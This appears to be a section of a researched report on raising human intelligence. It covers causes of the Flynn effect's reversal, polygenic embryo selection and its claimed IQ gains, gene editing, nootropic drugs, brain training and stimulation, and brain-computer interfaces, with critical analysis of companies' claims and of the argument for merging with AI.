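One possible cause of the reversal of the Flynn effect is that people memorise less. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue that schools moved away from explicit teaching and memorisation just as calculators and the internet made it easy to hand mental work to a device (cognitive offloading). They think both changes, along with constant digital distraction, contributed to the reversal.

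Their reasoning starts from how people become skilled. Repeatedly recalling a fact strengthens the memory and links it to others. With enough practice, a person can use the fact without effort, as a chess master recognises a position at a glance. Someone who looks the fact up each time misses this practice. A student who remembers only that an AI system can explain photosynthesis doesn't know how plants turn sunlight into energy, and will find it harder to judge whether the system's explanation is right.

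This account of learning is reasonable, but much of it can't explain the first falls, because they began too early. Norwegian scores began to drop with men born after 1975, who took the army's test from about 1994. Hardly any of them had used the web at school, and smartphones were more than a decade away. Chatbots can't have caused any of the well-documented falls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after nearly all the tests had been taken.

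Calculators and changes in teaching did come early enough, and they would have affected younger brothers more than older ones, as the Norwegian comparison requires. Scores fell in the word and number sections, where less memorising and less practice at arithmetic should do the most damage. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that other researchers have blamed the Norwegian fall partly on reliance on digital tools for calculation and on outdated words in the vocabulary section. The army also converted the arithmetic section to multiple choice in the 1990s, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. But, as Wahlkrantz and Melin warn, faults in a test do not rule out a real decline in ability.

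Germany is in some ways the reverse case. Oberleiter and colleagues found that students' scores fell after 2012, as smartphones spread. Their test required hardly any memorised knowledge, so distraction might explain the fall better than a loss of such knowledge would. But Fuchs found rising scores over much of the same period.

The hypothesis is therefore plausible for arithmetic in Norway and unproven elsewhere. A good test would follow the study of Norway's school reform and compare areas that brought in calculators or dropped memorisation at different times. Experiments on whether AI tools weaken their users' skills concern people today, so they can't show what happened to people born in the 1970s.

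### How much further scores could rise

Removing a deprivation can raise IQ scores only once. A child who gets enough iodine gains nothing from twice as much, and a country that has eliminated a childhood disease can't eliminate it again. These gains should therefore be largest in places that still have malnutrition, untreated infections or short schooling. Winter and colleagues note that some countries have gained 7 or 8 points a decade, compared with about 3 in the United States, so rapid improvement is possible when conditions are right.

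Schooling has no such obvious stopping point, but the gains from each extra year seem to shrink. The Norwegian study estimated that two extra years added about 7 points for pupils who would have left after seven years. Eriksson and colleagues estimated that a four-year university course adds less than 2. These figures come from different countries and methods, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had directly tested whether the gains level off. Still, a rich country where most young people already stay in school until 18 probably can't add many points by keeping them there longer, though better teaching might do more.

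The Dickens-Flynn model allows for another large rise, since any lasting change that made everyday life more mentally demanding could restart the loop. But governments would have to know which change to make, and researchers still disagree about what started the last rise. Even a reform known to work takes effect slowly. Norway took 17 years to extend its longer schooling to the whole country, and pupils in the last areas to adopt it then still had to grow up.

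## Choosing and editing embryos for intelligence

Unlike better schools or nutrition, embryo selection changes which child is born. Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to predict the intelligence of each embryo, then have the one with the highest prediction implanted. If the best current predictions are right, choosing the top embryo of ten raises a child's expected IQ by about 6 or 7 points over choosing at random. Nobody has yet followed children chosen this way to see whether the gain appears. Repeated selection in the laboratory or editing many genes at once might add much more, but neither works in humans yet.

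### How a polygenic score works

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of places, and geneticists call each alternative version a variant. To build a polygenic score for intelligence, researchers start with hundreds of thousands of people who have taken a reasoning test and given a DNA sample. For each variant, they estimate how much test scores rise or fall with every copy a person carries. They then add up the estimated effects:

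score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant, because they inherit one set of DNA from each parent. Each copy has a tiny effect, which for height ranges from about 0.1 to 1 millimetre (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). A useful score therefore needs a great many variants, and some scores now include about 7 million.

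A polygenic score can predict test results without including any gene that affects the brain. If a variant that does nothing happens to be common in a region with good schools, its carriers will do better on the test and the variant will get a positive weight. Parents' genes can have a similar effect. Children inherit variants that made their parents keen readers and also grow up in a house full of books, so the weights of those variants can partly reflect the home.

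None of this helps a couple choose between their own embryos, which have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home. Comparing siblings removes most of the problem. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child inherits, so if the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better on the test, the genes themselves are probably responsible. As Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* points out, embryos from one couple are genetically siblings, so a sibling comparison is almost exactly what embryo selection needs.

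Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the scores lose when comparing siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. Herasight, which sells embryo screening, reported a much smaller loss for its own score, using 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British research database. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the score's effect fell from 0.41 among unrelated people to 0.36 between siblings. Part of the difference between the two findings may be because Herasight left out data on how long people stayed in education, which predict less well within families.

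### From a score to IQ points

The gain from choosing the top embryo depends on how much the predictions vary within one family and how many embryos the couple has.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Siblings vary less than strangers. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies between children of the same parents, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2). With an R² of 0.19, that is 4.6 points. (R² here should count only the prediction that survives the sibling comparison.)

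The next step is to ask how far the best of n embryos will stand above the average. For a bell curve, the answer in standard deviations is the expected maximum of n random draws, written i. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The expected gain is therefore

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × i.

With an R² of 0.19 and ten embryos, this gives 15 × 0.308 × 1.54, or about 7.1 points. Five embryos give 5.4 points and twenty give 8.6, so extra embryos soon add little. Better prediction helps more, although R² has to quadruple for the gain to double.

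Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential early estimate in 2014. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among each couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above average, which is 7.5 × 1.54. A standard deviation of 7.5 points corresponds to an R² of 0.5, so they were estimating what a very good score could do, although no such score existed.

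Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used existing scores. They simulated embryos from real people's DNA and assumed five per couple, the typical number from one IVF cycle according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points, which implies an R² of about 0.04 under the formula.

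Others have estimated the most that embryo selection could gain using scores built from common genetic variants. However many people researchers test, such a score can't predict more of the variation in intelligence than those variants explain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, put that share at 33 per cent or more and the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a later estimate from siblings, 14 per cent, and got 6 points.

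| Estimate | Share of variance predicted | Embryos | Gain over an average embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, hypothetical score | 50% | 10 | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | about 4% | 5 | 2.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 33% | 10 | 9 points |
| Gusev, ceiling from sibling data | 14% | 10 | 6 points |
| Herasight, before correcting for test error | 13% | 10 | 5.8 points |
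| Herasight, after correcting for test error | 21% | 10 | 7.4 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, September 2026 | 19% | 10 | 7.2 points |

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of R². With the same R² and the same number of embryos, they would be almost the same.

These are all averages, and one child can easily differ from them. The range that contains 95 per cent of people's IQs is about 59 points wide. Knowing a person's score, if it has an R² of 0.19, narrows the range for that person to about 53. Karavani and colleagues also checked height predictions in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families and was shorter than the family average in five. Their height score was a much better predictor than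 their IQ score.

### The 14-point claim

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, began selling embryo analysis in June 2025 and introduced new prediction models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026).

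The company's whitepaper supports a smaller number. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected advantage over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gap from top to bottom is 10.8 points and the advantage over the average is 5.4. The formula gives nearly identical figures, so the whitepaper's arithmetic is sound. But the advertising is misleading, because a couple who didn't use the test would pick an embryo more or less at random with respect to IQ, and would rarely pick the worst. Gusev made this objection in The Infinitesimal before the whitepaper came out, arguing that parents don't actually face a choice between the top embryo and the bottom one.

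InfoVaticana reports a different objection from the computational biologist Lior Pachter. Nucleus's 10.8-point figure assumes that people do not choose partners who resemble them in intelligence, which Pachter says is false. If similar people have been marrying for generations, each parent's two copies of DNA will be more alike than chance would make them, and the embryos will differ less. The "half" in the formula is then too high. If only 40 per cent of the score's variance lay within families, for example, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.1 points to 6.4. Pachter is probably right about the direction of the error, but a correction of this size would leave most of the gain.

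On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that Nucleus change or drop such claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Herasight had earlier criticised Nucleus for using outdated or very small scores, including one for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder with only 12 variants. Herasight is a competitor, though, and its criticism concerned products that predated Vitruvian.

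### Short tests and the correction for error

Both companies rely on UK Biobank, whose main reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Critics can fairly question whether a genetic score that predicts performance on such a short test also predicts intelligence.

People often get noticeably different scores when they retake this test, and the two scores correlate at only about 0.61. This random error makes any predictor look less accurate than it is, because DNA cannot predict whether someone will misread a question. Statisticians correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For Herasight's score, this gives 0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456. The correction raises the share of variance predicted between siblings from 13 to 21 per cent, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. Nucleus's 19 per cent is much closer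 to the corrected figure, so the company probably made a similar adjustment.

The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability and not the result of one short test. But it assumes that all stable differences in test scores reflect general ability. If the test partly measures some narrower skill with words and numbers, the corrected figure is too high.

Herasight's second sample helps with this. In it, 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten took ten tests of memory, vocabulary and other abilities. This broader measure has less random error, so the correction matters less: the score's effect was 0.36 before correction and 0.41 after. For ten embryos, that means a gain of 5.9 to 6.7 points. The sample is small, and even the lower estimate could be off by nearly 2 points either way.

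The correction also explains much of the gap between the companies and Gusev, whose 14 per cent ceiling applies to test scores, including their measurement error. If the tests behind it were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the ceiling for ability itself would be about 23 per cent, more than either company reports. A gain of 6 or 7 points from ten embryos therefore seems believable. It would be more convincing if outsiders could check the genetic scores, but Herasight keeps its full method and the weights for each variant secret for commercial reasons. It did find the same general pattern with a score built from public data.

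Gusev also noted that a person's IQ score changes by about 8 points, on average, between tests taken 30 days apart, which is more than selection would add. This comparison shows how small the gain is for one child. But the change between tests is mostly noise that averages out over time, whereas a genetic advantage, if real, should persist.

### Ancestry, embryo numbers and side effects

Most people in the genetic databases have European ancestry, and the scores work less well for everyone else. Many variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the true cause, and these pairings differ between populations. In Herasight's American sample, the score kept 89 per cent of its effect among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian children. The last estimate comes from only 136 children and is very uncertain.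 Because the gain is proportional to the effect, a gain of 7 points for a European couple would be about 4.6 points for an African American couple.

Genetic effects can also change over time. Porneso gives the extreme example of an education score based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about women today. Current scores are based on people who grew up decades ago, and companies are applying them to children who will go to school in the 2030s.

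Many couples will not have ten embryos. People usually turn to IVF because they have trouble conceiving, and the number of viable embryos falls as the mother gets older. Porneso considers five the practical minimum and concludes that selection suits couples who can produce ten or more, which makes it a poor fit for the infertile. The top embryo may also fail to become a baby, and if a couple with ten embryos then uses the second best, the expected gain drops from 7.1 points to 4.6. Couples who also want to avoid heart disease or diabetes will give up part of the IQ gain, since the embryo with the best score for one trait seldom has the best score for another.

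A couple who select for intelligence may also select for traits they do not want. Gusev lists a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, and a much weaker one between IQ and anorexia. Educational attainment, which some scores use as a stand-in for intelligence, has a correlation of 0.28 with bipolar disorder. He calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Herasight replied by checking 20 psychological traits in its American sample. Children with higher scores had fewer attention problems and psychotic-like experiences, and slightly fewer autistic traits. This is mildly reassuring about autism, but it provides little evidence about bipolar disorder or anorexia, because those usually appear after the age of ten.

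A higher score may not make for a better life. Among the British siblings Herasight studied, those with higher scores had somewhat more education and income, but were no happier overall and no more satisfied with their work.

The main professional bodies oppose selling the test. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that "current evidence does not support the predictive accuracy, safety, or clinical value" of screening embryos with polygenic scores. This is hard to dispute for safety and clinical value, since no one has followed the children. But the sibling results support the test's predictive accuracy more than the statement implies, at least for Europeans.

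### More embryos and repeated selection

A couple could have hundreds of embryos if laboratories could make eggs from other cells, such as stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice. If it worked in people, it would remove the shortage of eggs and the need to collect them from the woman's body, but the gain would rise much more slowly than the number of embryos. With an R² of 0.19, the best of 100 embryos would be about 11.6 IQ points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 15. A couple with five embryos would need about 60 to double their gain.

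Selecting repeatedly could achieve far more. Shulman described the idea, iterated embryo selection, in 2009, and he and Bostrom developed it in their 2014 paper. The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs from different embryos to make new embryos.
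4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

Iterated embryo selection is similar to animal breeding, but a generation takes only about six months because it doesn't have to grow up. If every round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 points in two and a half years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical potential at several standard deviations and describes making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells as the main technical obstacle.

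The gain would probably be less than 35 points. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, so later rounds would add less than earlier ones. Each round also reshuffles the DNA, which gradually separates the markers in the score from the nearby variants that affect intelligence, so the score would become less accurate. After several rounds, the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has, and researchers would be assuming that effects measured among ordinary people still add up far outside the ordinary range.

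The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them. Breeding repeatedly from one couple's embryos would cause inbreeding, so the process would need many donors or have to use some of its selection to remove harmful variants. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could make the procedure less appealing to parents.

### Why editing is harder than choosing

Selection can only pick from what the parents already carry. Editing could, in principle, give an embryo a variant that neither parent has.

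In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited the DNA of human zygotes, or single-cell embryos, at two places in the genome (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The team used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Earlier attempts with the gene-editing tool CRISPR had damaged embryos' DNA, and Egli's team wanted to show that base editing could avoid this. They were not trying to treat a disease, and nobody implanted the embryos. Nucleus supports the research. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, called the work a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements".

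The Columbia experiment is a long way from enhancing intelligence. Suppose that 10,000 variants, each present in half of all copies of the genome, have equal effects on IQ and together account for 35 per cent of its variance. Each copy of a favourable variant would then add about 0.13 points. If the experiment's two edits had been the best possible for intelligence and had changed both copies at each site, they would have added about half a point. Matching the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would take nearly 60 changes. Real variants differ in their effects, so starting with the largest would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than two.

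Every extra edit also adds a risk of error. If each of 57 edits had a 99 per cent chance of working cleanly, an invented and perhaps generous figure, only 56 per cent of embryos would have no mistakes.

The bigger obstacle to editing is that researchers mostly do not know which variants to edit. Porneso notes that nearly all the variants in polygenic scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that it is difficult to prove a causal link even with the most advanced laboratory methods. Selection doesn't require this knowledge, because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the whole surrounding stretch of DNA, including the unknown causal variant. Editing the marker alone leaves that variant unchanged, so the child gains nothing. Editing is therefore much more promising for diseases such as sickle cell anaemia, where scientists know the single mutation responsible.

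### What selection would do to a whole population

*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) reports that about 2 per cent of American babies come from IVF. If every one of those couples chose the best of ten embryos, for an average gain of 7.1 points per child, the average IQ of that year's babies would rise by 0.02 × 7.1, or about 0.14 points. The Flynn effect, at three points a decade, added that much in less than six months. The average for the whole population would rise even more slowly, as selected children gradually replaced older people.

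The effect would be larger at the top of the scale. A selected child of average parents would be about three times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 145, and the number of such people born that year would rise by around 5 per cent. Though small, this increase might matter more than the change in average IQ if a few exceptional people do most of the important research.

Most couples could not afford to take part. Komando says Nucleus's test costs about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford, and Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies put pressure on parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Public funding could reduce the price barrier, but it would not help people whose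 ancestry makes the scores less accurate, and it might increase the pressure on parents who would rather not choose.

How much the inequality matters depends on how well the scores work. If they are nearly worthless, there is little reason to fear a genetic elite, and the bigger concern is parents wasting their money. If selecting on them adds 6 or 7 points, the advantage is modest for one child but could accumulate in families that select generation after generation.

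That would take a long time by the standards of current AI forecasts, since a baby from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will not turn 20 until 2047. In the abstract of their paper, which MIRI's *New Paper* reproduces, Shulman and Bostrom judged that embryo selection alone might have significant effects over the next 50 years, but probably not drastic ones.

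## Drugs, brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces

Embryo selection can't help anyone already alive. Adults who want to think better can try drugs, mental exercises or brain stimulation, but in healthy people these produce small gains at best, mostly in memory and attention. A few dozen people with paralysis now have brain implants, which have let some of them move a cursor as fast as with an ordinary mouse, or produce speech at a third to a half of the normal rate. Nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning.

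### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that carry signals between neurons, so more of each stays available. Amphetamine, the active ingredient of Adderall, also makes neurons release more of both. Doctors prescribe these stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Healthy people take all three to try to concentrate longer and remember more. Some of the benefit may come from increased motivation. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous work such as mathematical exercises.

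Researchers usually report a standardised effect, which is the difference between average scores on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2 would be 3 points on the IQ scale, if the tests measured IQ. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites a pooled effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, which would be 21 points on the same scale. But according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018), the same meta-analysis found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control).

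Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials again in 2020 and found much smaller effects: 0.21 for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil and no reliable effect for amphetamine. Methylphenidate's largest effect was on recall, at 0.43. *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015) also reports that stimulants help mainly on tests taken some time after learning, so the drugs may help stabilize new memories.

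Part of the gain from stimulants probably comes from simply being more awake. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (2022) notes that stimulants, like caffeine, do more for people who are short of sleep. Users also tend to overrate them. *Enhancement stimulants* (2013) describes a placebo-controlled study of Adderall that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and executive function, although participants believed they had done better on the drug.

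The drugs may even make people worse at hard problems. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues tested 40 healthy people on methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo. The task was to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. People on the drugs seem to have worked harder without reasoning better, because they took longer and tried more combinations but filled their knapsacks with less valuable sets than on the placebo.

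### Training and stimulating the brain

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it for a few seconds, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory tend to reason better, so training it might improve reasoning. In the best-known exercise, n-back, a person watches a sequence of letters or positions and reports whether each one matches the one n steps earlier. The value of n increases as the person improves.

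Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training in 2015 and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests, or 3 to 4 IQ points. That would be about half the gain predicted for embryo selection using the best genetic scores, and an adult could get it within weeks. But the result depends heavily on the comparison group. People who have trained for a month expect to improve and may try harder on the final test than people who did nothing.

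Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme published a meta-analysis of 87 publications on working memory training in 2016. Trained people did better on other tests of working memory, but they were not reliably better at reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic than people who had spent the time on some other activity. Studies with bigger gains in working memory did not have bigger gains in these other skills, which is hard to explain if better working memory leads to better reasoning.

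Electrical stimulation usually passes a current of 1 or 2 milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it should make some of them slightly more likely to fire. In magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces a current strong enough to trigger neurons directly.

In 2016, Mancuso and colleagues pooled 31 articles on electrical stimulation and working memory. Stimulation alone had a small effect, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for unpublished negative results. Stimulation during working-memory training slightly increased the gains from training. A 2014 meta-analysis by Brunoni and Vanderhasselt found that people answered n-back tasks faster and more accurately with magnetic stimulation, but the analysis combined healthy people with psychiatric patients.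 Because n-back practice transfers poorly to other tasks, a better n-back score is weak evidence of better thinking.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads from the brain or writes to it directly. To help a paralysed man speak, surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes the implant company's system, in which a robot inserts flexible threads that carry the electrodes and connect to an implant in the skull. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and each electrode picks up the pulses of nearby neurons. The device counts these pulses many times a second, producing a stream of numbers for each electrode.

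A program called a decoder then works out what the man was trying to say. To train it, researchers ask him to try to say sentences shown on a screen, so they know which sounds he intended at each moment. The decoder learns which patterns of pulses go with which sounds, and a language model chooses the most likely words, much as a phone keyboard does. The computer then displays the sentence or speaks it aloud. Cursor control works the same way, except that the decoder detects intended hand movements.

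The signals from brain implants drift as electrodes shift and cells change their activity, so a decoder gradually becomes less accurate. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users needed to recalibrate for only ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

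How much a device can read depends on where its electrodes are. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, puts them inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) report a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's device. They estimate about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for electrodes inside a blood vessel. The test measured how well a decoder could identify sounds that researchers played to sheep, so it shows how much the device can pick up but doesn't measure how fast a person could express anything through it.

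Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Many neurons carry signals about the same movement, so a decoder can work from a small sample of them. A device that writes has to produce the right pattern in the right cells, but current from an electrode spreads to whatever cells are nearby. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. Results have since improved. In a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a newer retinal implant, 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. Electrodes in the brain can also produce sensations of touch, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites work in which this feedback improved a user's control of a robotic arm. These sensations are still far simpler than facts or ideas.

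### Restored speech and movement

The table compares the leading trials of decoded speech, which had one participant each, with phone typing and conversation. The speeds for 2023, phone typing and conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), and the Stanford error rate comes from 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026).

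| | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, 2023 | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 1,024 | about 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | 56 | 125,000 | under 1% on set sentences |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | – | – |
| Conversation | 160 | – | – |

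The Davis trial is the best evidence that such a device can work in everyday life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences and rated 92 per cent of them as at least mostly correct. Neuralink's result comes from one person's first week of use. According to ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the company has not said what kind of speaking task it used. This matters because free conversation is harder to decode than set sentences.

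Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. A correct choice among N targets is worth about log₂(N) bits, and wrong choices count against the total. On a grid of 30 × 30 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record, announced in October 2026, is 11.32 bits per second, or slightly more than one correct click a second on that grid. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. The best implant user may be faster than most people with a mouse, as Neuralink maintains, though Antipov warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring.

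Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study that could support an application to sell the device. Synchron, which threads its electrodes into a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, had implanted ten people by 2025. That year, Paradromics made its first recording in a person, using a device inserted briefly during epilepsy surgery. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, had no device in people when it launched in January 2026. It planned to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

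All these trials aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. A man who cannot speak benefits greatly from an implant that produces 56 words a minute, but a healthy person who used it instead of talking would lose most of their speed. The cursor record comes closest to enhancement, but it covers only pointing. Emma Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, still treat implants that improve cognition as a prospect. Devices that need no surgery are easier to try on healthy people. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes a system that decoded sentences from the brain activity of nine volunteers as they typed them, so it could only recover text that a keyboard had already recorded.

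### The bandwidth argument

Musk wants Neuralink to do more than treat paralysis. Vance's *The Merge* presents the company's first patient as a possible forerunner of people who become one with machines, which is the future Musk expects. Musk argues that people exchange information too slowly to keep up with computers, a difficulty he summed up in 2018 as "we have a bandwidth problem". People may have ideas quickly, but they can express them only as fast as they type or talk, and they take in answers only as fast as they read or listen. As an AI system improved, a person working with it would increasingly slow it down. On Musk's account, a much faster link would let the person contribute at the speed of thought, and the pair could work as one mind.

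The argument needs thought to be much faster than speech or typing. Zheng and Meister estimate that it isn't, and that human behaviour of nearly every kind runs at about 10 bits per second. Their method is to count how many distinct outcomes a person could have chosen between in a given time. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

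10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

The typist's fingers could be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives about 18 bits per second.

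The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5, for choosing which button to press, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate for reading is 28 to 45. Their own figures for speech are 13 and 39, depending on how predictable language is assumed to be. This uncertainty does little to help the case for merging with machines, because the senses take in about a billion bits per second and people still act on a few dozen at most. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, accepts a range of 10 to 50. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he suggests that people may be limited by their thinking rather than their bodies.

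Measured the same way as typing, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second and ordinary conversation is about 13. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle. More electrodes are still useful because they make the decoder more accurate, but they don't give the user more to say. Angle compares them to the pixels of a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number takes only a few bits to send.

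Critics can object that these measurements leave out much of what brains do. Angle calculates that even a crude description of posture, which records 14 joints ten times a second, each in one of ten positions, takes about 465 bits per second. That matters to a paralysed person who wants to move naturally, but it has little to do with solving problems alongside an AI system. Jiang raises the more relevant doubt that all the estimates come from people using ordinary bodies, so the brain could carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured.

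Jiang nevertheless expects the gains from extra bandwidth to run out. A decoder may detect words the user means to say, but also words the user is reading, imagining or deciding against. Only the user can choose which of them to send. If the implant picked up a hundred half-formed sentences a second, the user would still have to sort through them at the usual speed.

A faster link also saves only the time that people now spend communicating. If someone working with an AI system spends 20 per cent of the day typing and speaking to it (an invented figure), an instant link would make them 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as productive. In chess, a typical position has about 32 legal moves, so a player needs only about 5 bits to communicate a move, however good it is. People lose to chess programs because they choose worse moves, and sending those moves straight from the brain would not change that.

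In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that screens already provide fast input to the brain, because the eyes deliver words well in a form it can digest. An AI system can put a 10,000-word report on a screen at once, but someone reading 240 words a minute needs about 40 minutes to finish it. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new information into the person's existing beliefs and skills, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider much harder than delivering the data.

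### Adding memory or processing

The best reply to all this is that an implant could do some of the thinking, as well as provide a faster channel, if the brain's own slowness is the limit. Zheng and Meister note that people can follow only one conversation at a party, and that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time. An implant that held more information in mind, or pursued several lines of thought at once, would address this weakness.

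A little evidence supports the memory half of the idea. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the patterns of activity during each patient's successful attempts to remember pictures, then stimulated the region with similar patterns during new attempts. Memory performance improved by about a third. The study was small, and epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have made up for a deficit. It also strengthened memories that the patients were forming themselves, which is much easier than supplying memories they never had.

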